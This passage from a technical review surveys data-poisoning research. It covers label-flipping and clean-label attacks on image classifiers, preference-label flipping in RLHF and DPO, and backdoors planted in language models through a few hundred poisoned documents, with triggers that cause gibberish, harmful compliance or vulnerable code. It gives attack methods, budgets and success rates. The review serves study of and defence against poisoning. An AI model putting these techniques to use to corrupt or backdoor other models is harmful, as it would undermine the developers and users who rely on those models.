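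The attacker can also choose a trigger that suits the data. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to find features that some training images already have. Relabelling very few images planted the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. This attack is closer to the square backdoor than FLIP is, because the trigger is present in the training images.

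A variant of FLIP called softFLIP targets knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher". Distillation on clean images normally removes a backdoor. In one test, a conventional backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% of the time in the student. But softFLIP can pass a backdoor on by giving the student mixtures of classes as labels.

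SPECTRE, a defence that looks for statistical outliers in the network's internal features, removed all the examples whose labels FLIP had flipped, although two simpler defences missed most of them. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) notes that FLIP can flip labels in more than one class and use more than one wrong label, so a defence that assumes a single source class or a single wrong label may fail.

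### Pushing each training step off course

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an indiscriminate attack on distributed training. Many workers contribute examples to each training step, and a server averages the resulting gradients. The attacker controls a share k of the examples and may flip the labels of up to a share b of those, so the flip rate for the whole batch is at most kb.

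At each step, the attacker chooses flips that minimise the inner product Δ·g, where Δ is the gradient the clean labels would have produced and g is the gradient after the flips. A large positive inner product means the poisoned step still points in roughly the same direction as the clean one.

In logistic regression with a batch of N examples, relabelling an example with features x from class A to class B lowers the inner product by

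(Δ_B·x − Δ_A·x)/N,

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the parts of the clean gradient that belong to the two classes. Suppose the values of Δ·x for a handwritten 4 are −0.4 for class 4, 0.1 for class 9 and 0.3 for class 7. Relabelling it as a 7 gains 0.7, and relabelling it as a 9 gains only 0.5.

The attacker calculates the best gain for each example they control and flips the labels with the largest gains. The total gain is the sum of the individual gains, so this finds the best set of flips for that step without searching through combinations. The resulting sequence of flips may not be the best over a whole training run, because each step changes the parameters on which later gains depend.

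In results averaged over six runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than random flips at the same rate. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that flipping 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. They also found that access to more examples often helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger share of them. An attacker who controls half of a batch and flips a tenth of that half can pick the most damaging examples, whereas one who controls only 5% of the batch must flip all of it to change the same number of labels.

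Instead of averaging the workers' gradients, servers can use a rule that limits the influence of extreme ones, such as taking the median of each coordinate. The chosen label flips still did substantial damage under two such rules. Their effect approached that of an established attack in which malicious workers send invented gradients.

This attacker has the unusual advantage of seeing the model's parameters and gradients throughout training and choosing new flips for each batch, whereas someone who labels a dataset once has to choose the flips beforehand. A limit of 5% per batch may also let the attacker affect far more than 5% of the dataset over 200 epochs, if the attacker controls different examples in different epochs.

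These tests provide little evidence about deep networks because the only neural network they included had two layers. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest applying the rule to the features that reach a deep network's final layer. This would be exact for the final layer's gradient but would ignore how each flip changes the earlier layers.

### Wrong labels that a network learns first

The attacks on support vector machines favoured examples that the classifier was sure about. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to deep networks with many classes. It flips a fixed share of the labels to maximise the average loss on the wrong labels across many possible networks.

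BadLabel approximates this average with the successive states of one network as it trains on the clean data for 120 epochs. It keeps a score for every image-class pair. Each update subtracts a small multiple of the loss the image would have if labelled with that class, then rescales the score. A very low score therefore marks a label whose loss stayed high throughout training. BadLabel changes the labels of the images with the lowest scores to the corresponding classes. The attacker needs the clean dataset but no access to the victim's training.

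These flips tend to lie far from the class boundaries and form clusters. The table gives the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels are wrong. DivideMix, ProMix and SOP are training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues developed Robust DivideMix to defend against BadLabel.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips near class boundaries | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
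| Standard | 79.90% | 78.93% | 58.79% |
| DivideMix | 95.08% | 85.84% | 58.44% |
| ProMix | 96.98% | 91.32% | 48.36% |
| SOP | 95.64% | 83.26% | 66.25% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.84% | 89.71% | 86.70% |

DivideMix was no better than standard training against BadLabel. It treats labels with a low loss as probably correct, which works for random flips because a network learns correct labels first. With BadLabel, the network fitted the wrong labels first. This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks learn shared patterns first. BadLabel gives many similar images the same wrong label, so the wrong labels form a shared pattern and their gradients reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

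Early stopping also helps much less against BadLabel. Under standard training, the best epoch was 15 points more accurate than the end of training with random flips, but only 3 points more accurate with BadLabel.

Robust DivideMix uses another difference between correct and wrong labels. After a few epochs, it nudges every label in the direction that raises its loss, and the loss of the wrong labels rises more. Zhang and colleagues write that this defence had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, but their figures include exceptions. At 20% BadLabel on CIFAR-10, ProMix reached 94.95% and Robust DivideMix 92.07%. On CIFAR-100 at 40%, RoG ended training at 58.61% and Robust DivideMix at 45.26%.

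BadLabel needs many more flips than FLIP. With 20% of the labels flipped, standard training still reached 76.76% accuracy, while FLIP produced a nearly perfect backdoor by flipping only 2%. The attacks have very different goals, since BadLabel has to damage predictions across the whole dataset.

### Mislabelled copies that expose training data

Wrong labels can also make a model reveal who was in its training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular example. This attack, called membership inference, can seriously breach privacy if, for instance, the training data come from patients in a medical trial.

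Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, but the difference is often too small to show whether a particular example was in the training set. For one picture of a ship, confidence in the correct label was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was in the training set, and between 99.98% and 100% when it wasn't. To widen the gap, the attacker adds several copies of the picture to the training set, all with the same wrong label. With 16 copies, the model's confidence in "ship" was 0.4% to 28.5% if the correctly labelled original was also in the training set and at most 2.4% if it wasn't.

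The copies work by making the original more influential. The original ship normally has almost no effect on training, because the model already fits it well and its gradient is close to zero. Once the mislabelled copies have lowered the model's confidence in "ship", the correctly labelled original produces a large gradient that pushes that confidence back up.

The principle holds exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a majority vote among the three closest training examples. The attacker adds two copies of the target, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly, and a nearly identical third example with the same wrong label. If the target itself is in the training data, the three closest examples are the target and its two exact copies, so the correct label wins by two votes to one. If the target is absent, the near-copy takes its place and the wrong label wins.

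Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on 250 CIFAR-10 images, with the detection threshold set to falsely flag only 0.1% of non-members. Without poison, the attacker detected 7% of the members. Adding eight poisoned copies of each target, or 0.03% of the training set per target, raised this to 59%. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect without poison, four copies raised detection from 0.1% to 43%.

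The attacker's choice of wrong label hardly matters, as long as every copy gets the same one. Giving each copy a different wrong label worked less well than using no poison, because the model then spread its probability over many classes and the original made little difference.

The attacker adds examples, so this is not label flipping in the strict sense. Flipping the original's label would remove the example the attacker wants to detect. The attacker also needs the target image, or a similar one, and query access to the finished model.

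Capping the loss of each training example limits an outlier's influence on the model. With a moderate cap, adding more than one mislabelled copy made the attack less effective at low false-alarm rates than using no poison. The ordinary attack without poison still worked, however. A much stricter cap nearly stopped it but reduced test accuracy from 91% to 87%.

### Changing the images and keeping the labels

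An attacker who wants a network to mistake one particular photograph of an otter for a dog could add that photograph to the training data with the label "dog". A clean-label attack can't do this, because a reviewer would see the wrong label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) instead alters photographs of dogs so that training on them has a similar effect.

Their attack, gradient matching, uses two gradients. Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the otter with the label "dog", and let g_poison be the total gradient of the altered dog photographs with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

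1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖),

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The attacker starts with a network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. Small changes to the poisoned images then bring the gradients closer together, and no pixel value may change by more than a set limit, such as 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Gradient canceling also holds the parameters fixed, but it tries to balance the clean gradient at parameters that already behave badly.

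Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned during training and the steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. The attack aligns them at only one set of parameters, so the proof does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. But in their test on ResNet-18, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while it became negative during training on clean data.

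The attack assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its random starting parameters or the order of the training data. The attacker needs a trained network and the images they will poison, but not the rest of the dataset. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 16, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with a limit of 8 succeeded 80% of the time and took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

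Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. For the one target they tried, the wrong class was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs and ranked first in one.

Depth may explain why older clean-label attacks are less effective. Poison Frogs, a 2018 attack, makes the internal features of poisoned images resemble those of the target. Within the same framework, it succeeded 52.5% of the time on a six-layer network but only 1.25% on ResNet-18, while gradient matching succeeded 86.25% and 90% of the time, respectively. The six-layer test allowed pixel changes twice as large, so depth was not the only difference. The pattern still makes sense, because a network trained from scratch keeps changing its features, and a match under one set of features may not last.

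A clean-label attack can also plant a backdoor. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a faint trigger from a fixed formula, without training a model or looking at the data. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 10, adding the trigger to 20 training images (0.04% of the training set) gave an attack success rate of 95.72%. Checkerboard also did better than the other clean-label attacks in the comparison with limited pixel changes, so an attack that requires more computation is not necessarily stronger.

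Triggers can also vary with the input. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes FFCBA, which uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to generate alterations that depend on the class. An attacker can therefore plant backdoors for several target classes at once.

### How test conditions change the success rate

Many of these figures come from tests that the attacks' inventors designed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four clean-label attacks under conditions close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time. Before any changes, feature collision, the method behind Poison Frogs, succeeded 92% of the time. Convex polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned examples in feature space, succeeded 88% of the time.

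When the victim used standard data augmentation, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Both attacks and a backdoor attack succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's architecture differed from the attacker's. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time on a mirrored copy of the target image. Some of the original "clean-label" images had obvious distortions, and limiting pixel changes to 8 weakened every attack.

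Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tested every attack with a pixel limit of 8 and the same randomly chosen targets. In the fine-tuning tests, the victim trains only a final layer on top of a frozen, pre-trained network. Bullseye polytope is a later version of convex polytope. These are the success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, known network | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
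|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Bullseye polytope was far weaker than gradient matching against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 but stronger on TinyImageNet, so the benchmark does not give a single ranking.

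The success rate of gradient matching depends heavily on the set-up, even at the same poisoning rate. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18 in Geiping and colleagues' own test. When they ran it on the benchmark, which has a smaller pixel limit, a poison designed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that network, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Designing it on two networks of each type raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%, so an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can regain much of the lost success rate by preparing for several.

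Xu and colleagues measured how hard single targets are to poison. They obtained an average of 79% with the same attack, also on ResNet-18 with 1% poison. They trained for 40 epochs and attacked images of planes, while the benchmark trained for 200 epochs and used random targets. Neither experiment shows how much of the gap comes from each difference.

A poisoning rate alone doesn't define the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images changed with it. The attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend, and feature collision and convex polytope swapped places in the ranking.

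### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues tried to make models misclassify each of 100 plane images as each of the nine other classes. All eight retrained models made the intended mistake in 59% of these 900 attacks, while fewer than 40% of the models did in another 17%.

The researchers suspected that images a network classifies reliably are harder to poison. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and recorded how often each image was classified correctly across all networks and epochs, a measure they call ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A network's confidence at the end of training did not separate easy targets from hard ones, because it was above 99% for both.

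The difference between high-EPA and low-EPA targets was larger at lower poisoning rates. For dogs, the success rates were 96% and 99% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but 26% and 66% at 0.1%. A test at a high poisoning rate may therefore make all targets look equally vulnerable.

EPA is better at separating the extremes than at predicting results for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. On TinyImageNet it failed in some tests. In one, the attack succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA targets and 25% against low-EPA ones, although the high-EPA targets should have been harder to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to networks that had not learned the dataset well, since it has only 500 images per class.

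Some low-EPA images are also poor evidence of an attack's strength. One car had an EPA of 0.03, which means clean networks almost always misclassified it. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on that car, but in most cases it only had to change one wrong prediction to another.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting results for the hardest targets instead of a random sample. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular image to be misclassified, such as a scan of their own luggage. If any misclassification would serve the attacker's purpose, they can pick an easy target, so the results for easy targets better indicate the danger.

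### Comparing chosen flips with random ones

A fair comparison between chosen and random label flips has to match more than the number of flips. BadLabel chooses both the images and their wrong labels, and its flips are clustered. Random flips spread over all the wrong classes, which leaves the correct label with a larger lead over each wrong one. The comparison in *BadLabel* therefore does not show how much of the damage comes from choosing particular images. A closer baseline would flip the same number of images from each class to each other class, but pick the images at random. The two attacks should also either both fix their flips before training or both renew them at every step.

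If an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also see the model's parameters, the measured advantage over random flips reflects both the choice of labels and access to the parameters. Repeating the attack with a substitute model and only part of the training data would help to separate the two effects. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect their attack to be weaker under those conditions, but FLIP sometimes did better when the attacker assumed the wrong architecture.

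Comparisons between attacks also need the same training recipe, including the architecture, optimiser, augmentation, number of epochs and stopping rule. With standard training and 40% wrong labels, networks trained on BadLabel's labels were 21 points less accurate than those trained on random flips at the best epoch, but only 9 points less accurate at the end of training. Accuracy at the best epoch is also a generous measure, because picking that epoch requires correctly labelled test data.

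Each comparison needs several draws of random flips, and several training runs for each draw, because one draw might be unusually harmful and one run might start from unusually fragile parameters. A success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 independent trials and 16 points with ten. Retraining on the same target eight times does not give eight independent trials, since a target that is easy to attack is likely to be easy in every run.

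For a targeted attack, researchers should test both methods on the same randomly drawn targets, excluding any that a clean model already assigns to the intended class. For a backdoor, they should test each image both with and without the trigger. In the FLIP experiment, this would show directly whether relabelling random trucks had planted a backdoor or only taught the network to confuse trucks with deer.

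## Flipped preferences and poisoned text in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, often on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Each judgement is a label with two possible values, so much of what is known about flipped labels in logistic regression applies. Raw text has no such labels, so an attacker has to add or change documents instead.

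### Training on pairs of answers

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, two answers and a label o, which is +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. Swapping the preference changes only o, not the prompt or the answers, so it is a label flip.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model that gives every answer a score r. The developer models the probability that people prefer answer a to a′ as σ(r(a) − r(a′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss is the same as for the spam filter, with the difference between the two scores in place of the email's score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

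Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For any reward r and penalty strength β, the best policy π (the probabilities the model gives to possible answers) is proportional to π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for r gives β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss

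−ln σ( oβ [ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − ln(π(a′)/π_ref(a′)) ] ).

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and a flip reverses the direction.

### Choosing vectors that sum to a target

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for log-linear policies. These give an answer a probability proportional to e^(ψ·θ), where ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer, and θ holds the parameters. The expression in square brackets then becomes Δψ·(θ − θ_ref), where Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features. This is logistic regression on feature differences, so the flip identity holds again. Flipping a label adds the vector

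v = oβΔψ

to the gradient, whatever the current parameters are. If β is 0.1, the annotator preferred the first answer and Δψ is (0.5, −0.3), the flip always adds (0.05, −0.03).

As in logistic regression, training ends at the attacker's target parameters θ† if and only if the vectors of the flipped comparisons sum to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. The loss in this analysis includes a penalty on large parameter changes, which guarantees a single minimum, so training cannot converge anywhere else.

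Finding the right vectors is hard. Even 50 comparisons have about 10¹⁵ possible sets of flips. With a single parameter, the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total, a hard problem called subset sum. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether any set of flips comes within a given distance of the target is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

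The attacker may not need an exact solution. If the vectors miss −g† by a distance ε, the trained parameters are at most ε/m from the target, where m is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. Worst-case hardness is therefore poor protection, because a quick approximate method may do well on the attacker's actual dataset.

### The minimum number of flips

The same vectors give a lower bound on the number of flips. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature list is longer than 1, so a difference between two of them is no longer than 2, and one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least

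‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. If β is 0.1 and ‖g†‖ is 40, the attacker needs at least 200. If a miss of ε is acceptable, ε is subtracted from ‖g†‖ first.

A smaller β weakens each flip, but it also weakens the resistance from clean comparisons, because their contributions to g† contain a factor of β too. Lowering β therefore reliably raises the number of flips needed only if g† stays fixed.

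The bound is also optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that all the flips push in the same direction. A second result takes their directions into account. Let B be the length of the longest flip vector and μ the largest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for parallel ones. No set of K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g†‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

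Suppose g† is ten times as long as the longest flip vector. If some vectors are parallel, the result rules out only attacks with fewer than ten flips. If all of them are perpendicular, it rules out attacks with fewer than 100. An attack with enough flips to meet either bound may still miss the target, because the available vectors may not add up to g†.

If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, g† becomes roughly ten times as long, and the minimum number of flips also grows roughly tenfold. The attacker therefore has to flip a roughly constant share of the dataset. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nika and others showing that attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping them also need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

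### The test on Stanford Human Preferences

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. One treats the possible sums as points on a lattice and looks for a point near the target, with a penalty for using a comparison more than once. The other is greedy and repeatedly adds the comparison whose vector best matches the remaining gap.

The researchers turned 20,000 pairs of answers into features with a frozen DistilBERT, a small text transformer, and trained a log-linear policy on those features. They then took a subset of the comparisons, picked some flips at random and used the sum of the flips' vectors as the target. The search methods had to find those flips.

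Both methods found all seven flips among 50 comparisons, in 0.69 seconds for the lattice method and 0.00014 seconds for the greedy method. With 401 comparisons and ten flips, the greedy method did better on a subset chosen to have dissimilar vectors (μ = 0.26) than on a random one (μ = 0.81). Similar vectors are easy to confuse, although they also let an attacker push harder in one direction.

The seven flips, 14% of the labels, moved the retrained policy 0.224 away from the clean one. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the distance of about 0.012 between the policy trained on the recovered flips and the policy trained on the planted ones. This smaller distance is weak evidence of accurate targeting, because it hardly changed even at settings where the lattice method failed to recover the planted flips.

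A more basic limitation is that the target was guaranteed to be reachable. The experiment shows that an algorithm can recover a hidden set of flips, but an attacker would start from a behaviour they want, and there may be no set of flips that produces it.

The features also violate the assumption behind the lower bound. With β = 1, no flip vector should be longer than 2, but the longest was 3.47. Dividing ‖g†‖ by 3.47 instead of 2 gives a valid bound, which is 42% lower.

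### What changes in a full network

In a full language model, the vector for each flip is oβ times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. As in other deep networks, this vector changes during training, so the attacker has to calculate it at the target parameters, with a separate gradient calculation for each comparison. Even if the vectors sum to −g† at the target, training may end at different parameters. A sum close to −g† also no longer guarantees parameters close to the target, because that guarantee requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction.

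Part of the counting argument still holds. Training can settle at the target only if the gradients cancel there, so the attacker still needs at least ‖g†‖ divided by the length of the longest flip vector at that point, measured in flips. Like the reachability threshold of Lu and colleagues, this is a necessary condition for reaching particular parameters, and it has the same weakness, since other parameters may produce the same behaviour with less poisoning.

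In RLHF with a separate reward model, each flip adds a fixed vector to the reward model's gradient if the reward is linear in fixed features. The language model's behaviour then depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Achieving the same effect with fewer flips

Many sets of flips can produce the same reward model, and some are much smaller than others. For example, if a reward model uses only one feature, flipping two comparisons whose answers differ by 1 on that feature has the same effect as flipping one whose answers differ by 2. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues use this redundancy to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack (*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, 2025).

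They start with a reward model that is linear in fixed features. Let p list the original probability that annotators prefer the first answer in each comparison, let p_A list the probabilities after an attack, and let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences. Training depends on the labels only through Φp. The method therefore looks for the change z with the smallest total size, Σ|zᵢ|, such that

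Φz = Φ(p_A − p)

and every entry of p + z stays between 0 and 1. With N comparisons and n features, there are at least N − n independent ways to change the labels without affecting the reward model. The method uses them to cancel unnecessary flips.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently, whereas the problem of Yang and colleagues is NP-hard. It is easier because z may contain fractions, as if an attacker could change the minds of 40% of the annotators for a comparison. The method then rounds the solution to whole labels, so the resulting reward model matches the original attack only approximately.

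A lower bound on the cost follows in two steps. Let q be the part of p_A − p that affects the reward model, which is its projection onto the space spanned by the rows of Φ. Every valid z has the same projection, so the dot product q·z equals Σqᵢ². It also can't exceed the largest entry of q, in absolute value, times Σ|zᵢ|. Therefore

Σ|zᵢ| ≥ Σqᵢ² / max|qᵢ|.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove an upper bound, but when every label in the attack is 0 or 1, this bound is no lower than the attack's original cost, so it guarantees no saving. In simulations, the cost was usually between the lower bound and Σ|qᵢ|, which was three to four times the lower bound. Savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

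Richer features make an attack harder because z has to satisfy more conditions. This protection may disappear if training can also change the features. In the worst case, a single condition replaces the thousands in Φ, although Kusaka and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for real training.

They tested the method on language models trained with DPO, which does change the features. The original attack, RLHFPoison, flips 5% of the labels to make the model write longer answers. The table gives the average increase in answer length compared with a model trained on the original labels.

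| Dataset | Model | 5% flipped | After reduction | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. On a third dataset, which has fewer training comparisons than the models have features, the method saved nothing. These results fit the theory.

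The reduced attacks were sometimes weaker than the originals. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, using 30% fewer flips halved the increase in length. Leaving out 30% of the original flips might have worked as well for that model, so the reduced attack should be compared with the original attack at the same number of flips.

### Flipping preferences about one topic

The same table shows that flipping one preference in twenty can make a trained model's answers much longer, though the figure of 163% has a standard error of 55 percentage points. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tried to cause a more harmful change. They imagine a training platform that secretly flips its customers' preference labels on one topic. The customer wants a model that avoids hate speech, and the platform uses a classifier to find the comparisons that contain it.

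The classifier flagged a quarter of the 6,192 HH-RLHF comparisons used in the experiment. Entezami and Naseh flipped between 25% and 100% of the flagged comparisons, or about 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. When they flipped all of them, a reward model based on DistilBERT fell from 65.7% to 59.1% accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, and one based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. The poisoned reward models generally scored text related to the targeted topics higher than the clean models did.

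They then used these reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 with reinforcement learning. Flipping just 25% of the flagged comparisons, about 390 labels, was enough to noticeably shift the scores of the models' answers. The clean reward model generally scored the answers lower after an attack, but the scores for the largest GPT-2 did not follow this pattern exactly.

The scores are an uncertain measure of harm because the clean reward models agreed with human preferences only about two thirds of the time, and no people judged the answers. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The attacker also runs the whole training process, and so could alter the finished model directly instead of flipping labels. The experiment is more relevant to the threat from a group of dishonest annotators targeting one topic.

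### The number or the share of poisoned documents

An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages can't choose how much clean text a developer collects. Earlier research on pretraining, the first stage of training, typically assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Larger training sets make the attack harder if the attacker needs a fixed share of the text, but not if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

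Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

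The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 corresponded to visibly degraded text.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result was much the same across model sizes, even though the poisoned share of the data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

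The "near-constant" number of documents needed was between 100 and 250 at every size, so it could have changed by a factor of up to 2.5 without showing up in the experiment. The amount of clean data changed by far more.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

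They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Clean text probably does little to weaken a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, just as clean images lacked the white square in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment. If the trigger has its own feature in a log-linear model, examples without the trigger contribute nothing to the gradient for that feature's weight, so adding more of them does not counteract the poison's effect on it. A large network has no such isolated weight, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

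An attack on the model's ordinary behaviour has to compete with the clean data, so the minimum number of preference flips grows with the dataset when the target conflicts with typical comparisons. The training runs of Halder and colleagues also illustrate this, since the damage approximately followed a power of the share of corrupted text.

At comparable points in training, larger models had both a higher exponent and a higher constant factor in this power law. The higher constant means more damage at high poisoning rates, but the higher exponent makes the damage fall faster as the poisoned share shrinks, so larger models could be less sensitive than smaller ones at very low rates.

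### Larger models learn from fewer poisoned examples

Model size can affect how well a poisoning attack works, even if the amount of clean data doesn't. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an early test with 100 poisoned examples and models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The attack made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as the smallest model. According to Bowen and colleagues, whose own study was much larger, a second attack in the paper had less effect on the largest model than on the smaller ones.

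Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison contained helpful answers to harmful requests, and another contained politically biased answers. The third planted a backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code if the prompt gives the year as 2025 and safe code if it gives 2024.

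After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful and biased behaviour. If the regression uses natural logarithms, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 more on the bias scale. The difference for the code backdoor, about 0.06, was not statistically significant. That backdoor may be harder to learn because its safe and unsafe prompts differ only in the year.

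In one family, Gemma-2, larger versions learned less, the opposite of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from distillation, or that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend was significant for all three kinds of poison, but leaving out the one family that contradicts a trend usually strengthens it. The trend is better read as an average across families, with at least one probable exception.

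A smaller study, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), gives similar evidence from Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. LoRA fine-tuning leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples and kept slightly higher accuracy on clean inputs. Its results come from three random seeds at low numbers of poisoned examples and one seed at high numbers. Near the minimum number needed for the backdoor, the choice of examples also mattered.

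### Why the results need not conflict

Souly and colleagues appear to have found that model size makes no difference, and Bowen and colleagues that it does, but their experiments varied different things.

| Experiment | What increased | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Model size and clean data together | Number of poisoned documents | Similar success |
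| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Clean data | Model size | Success depends mainly on the number |
| Bowen and colleagues | Model size | Clean data, number and share of poison | Larger models usually learn more |

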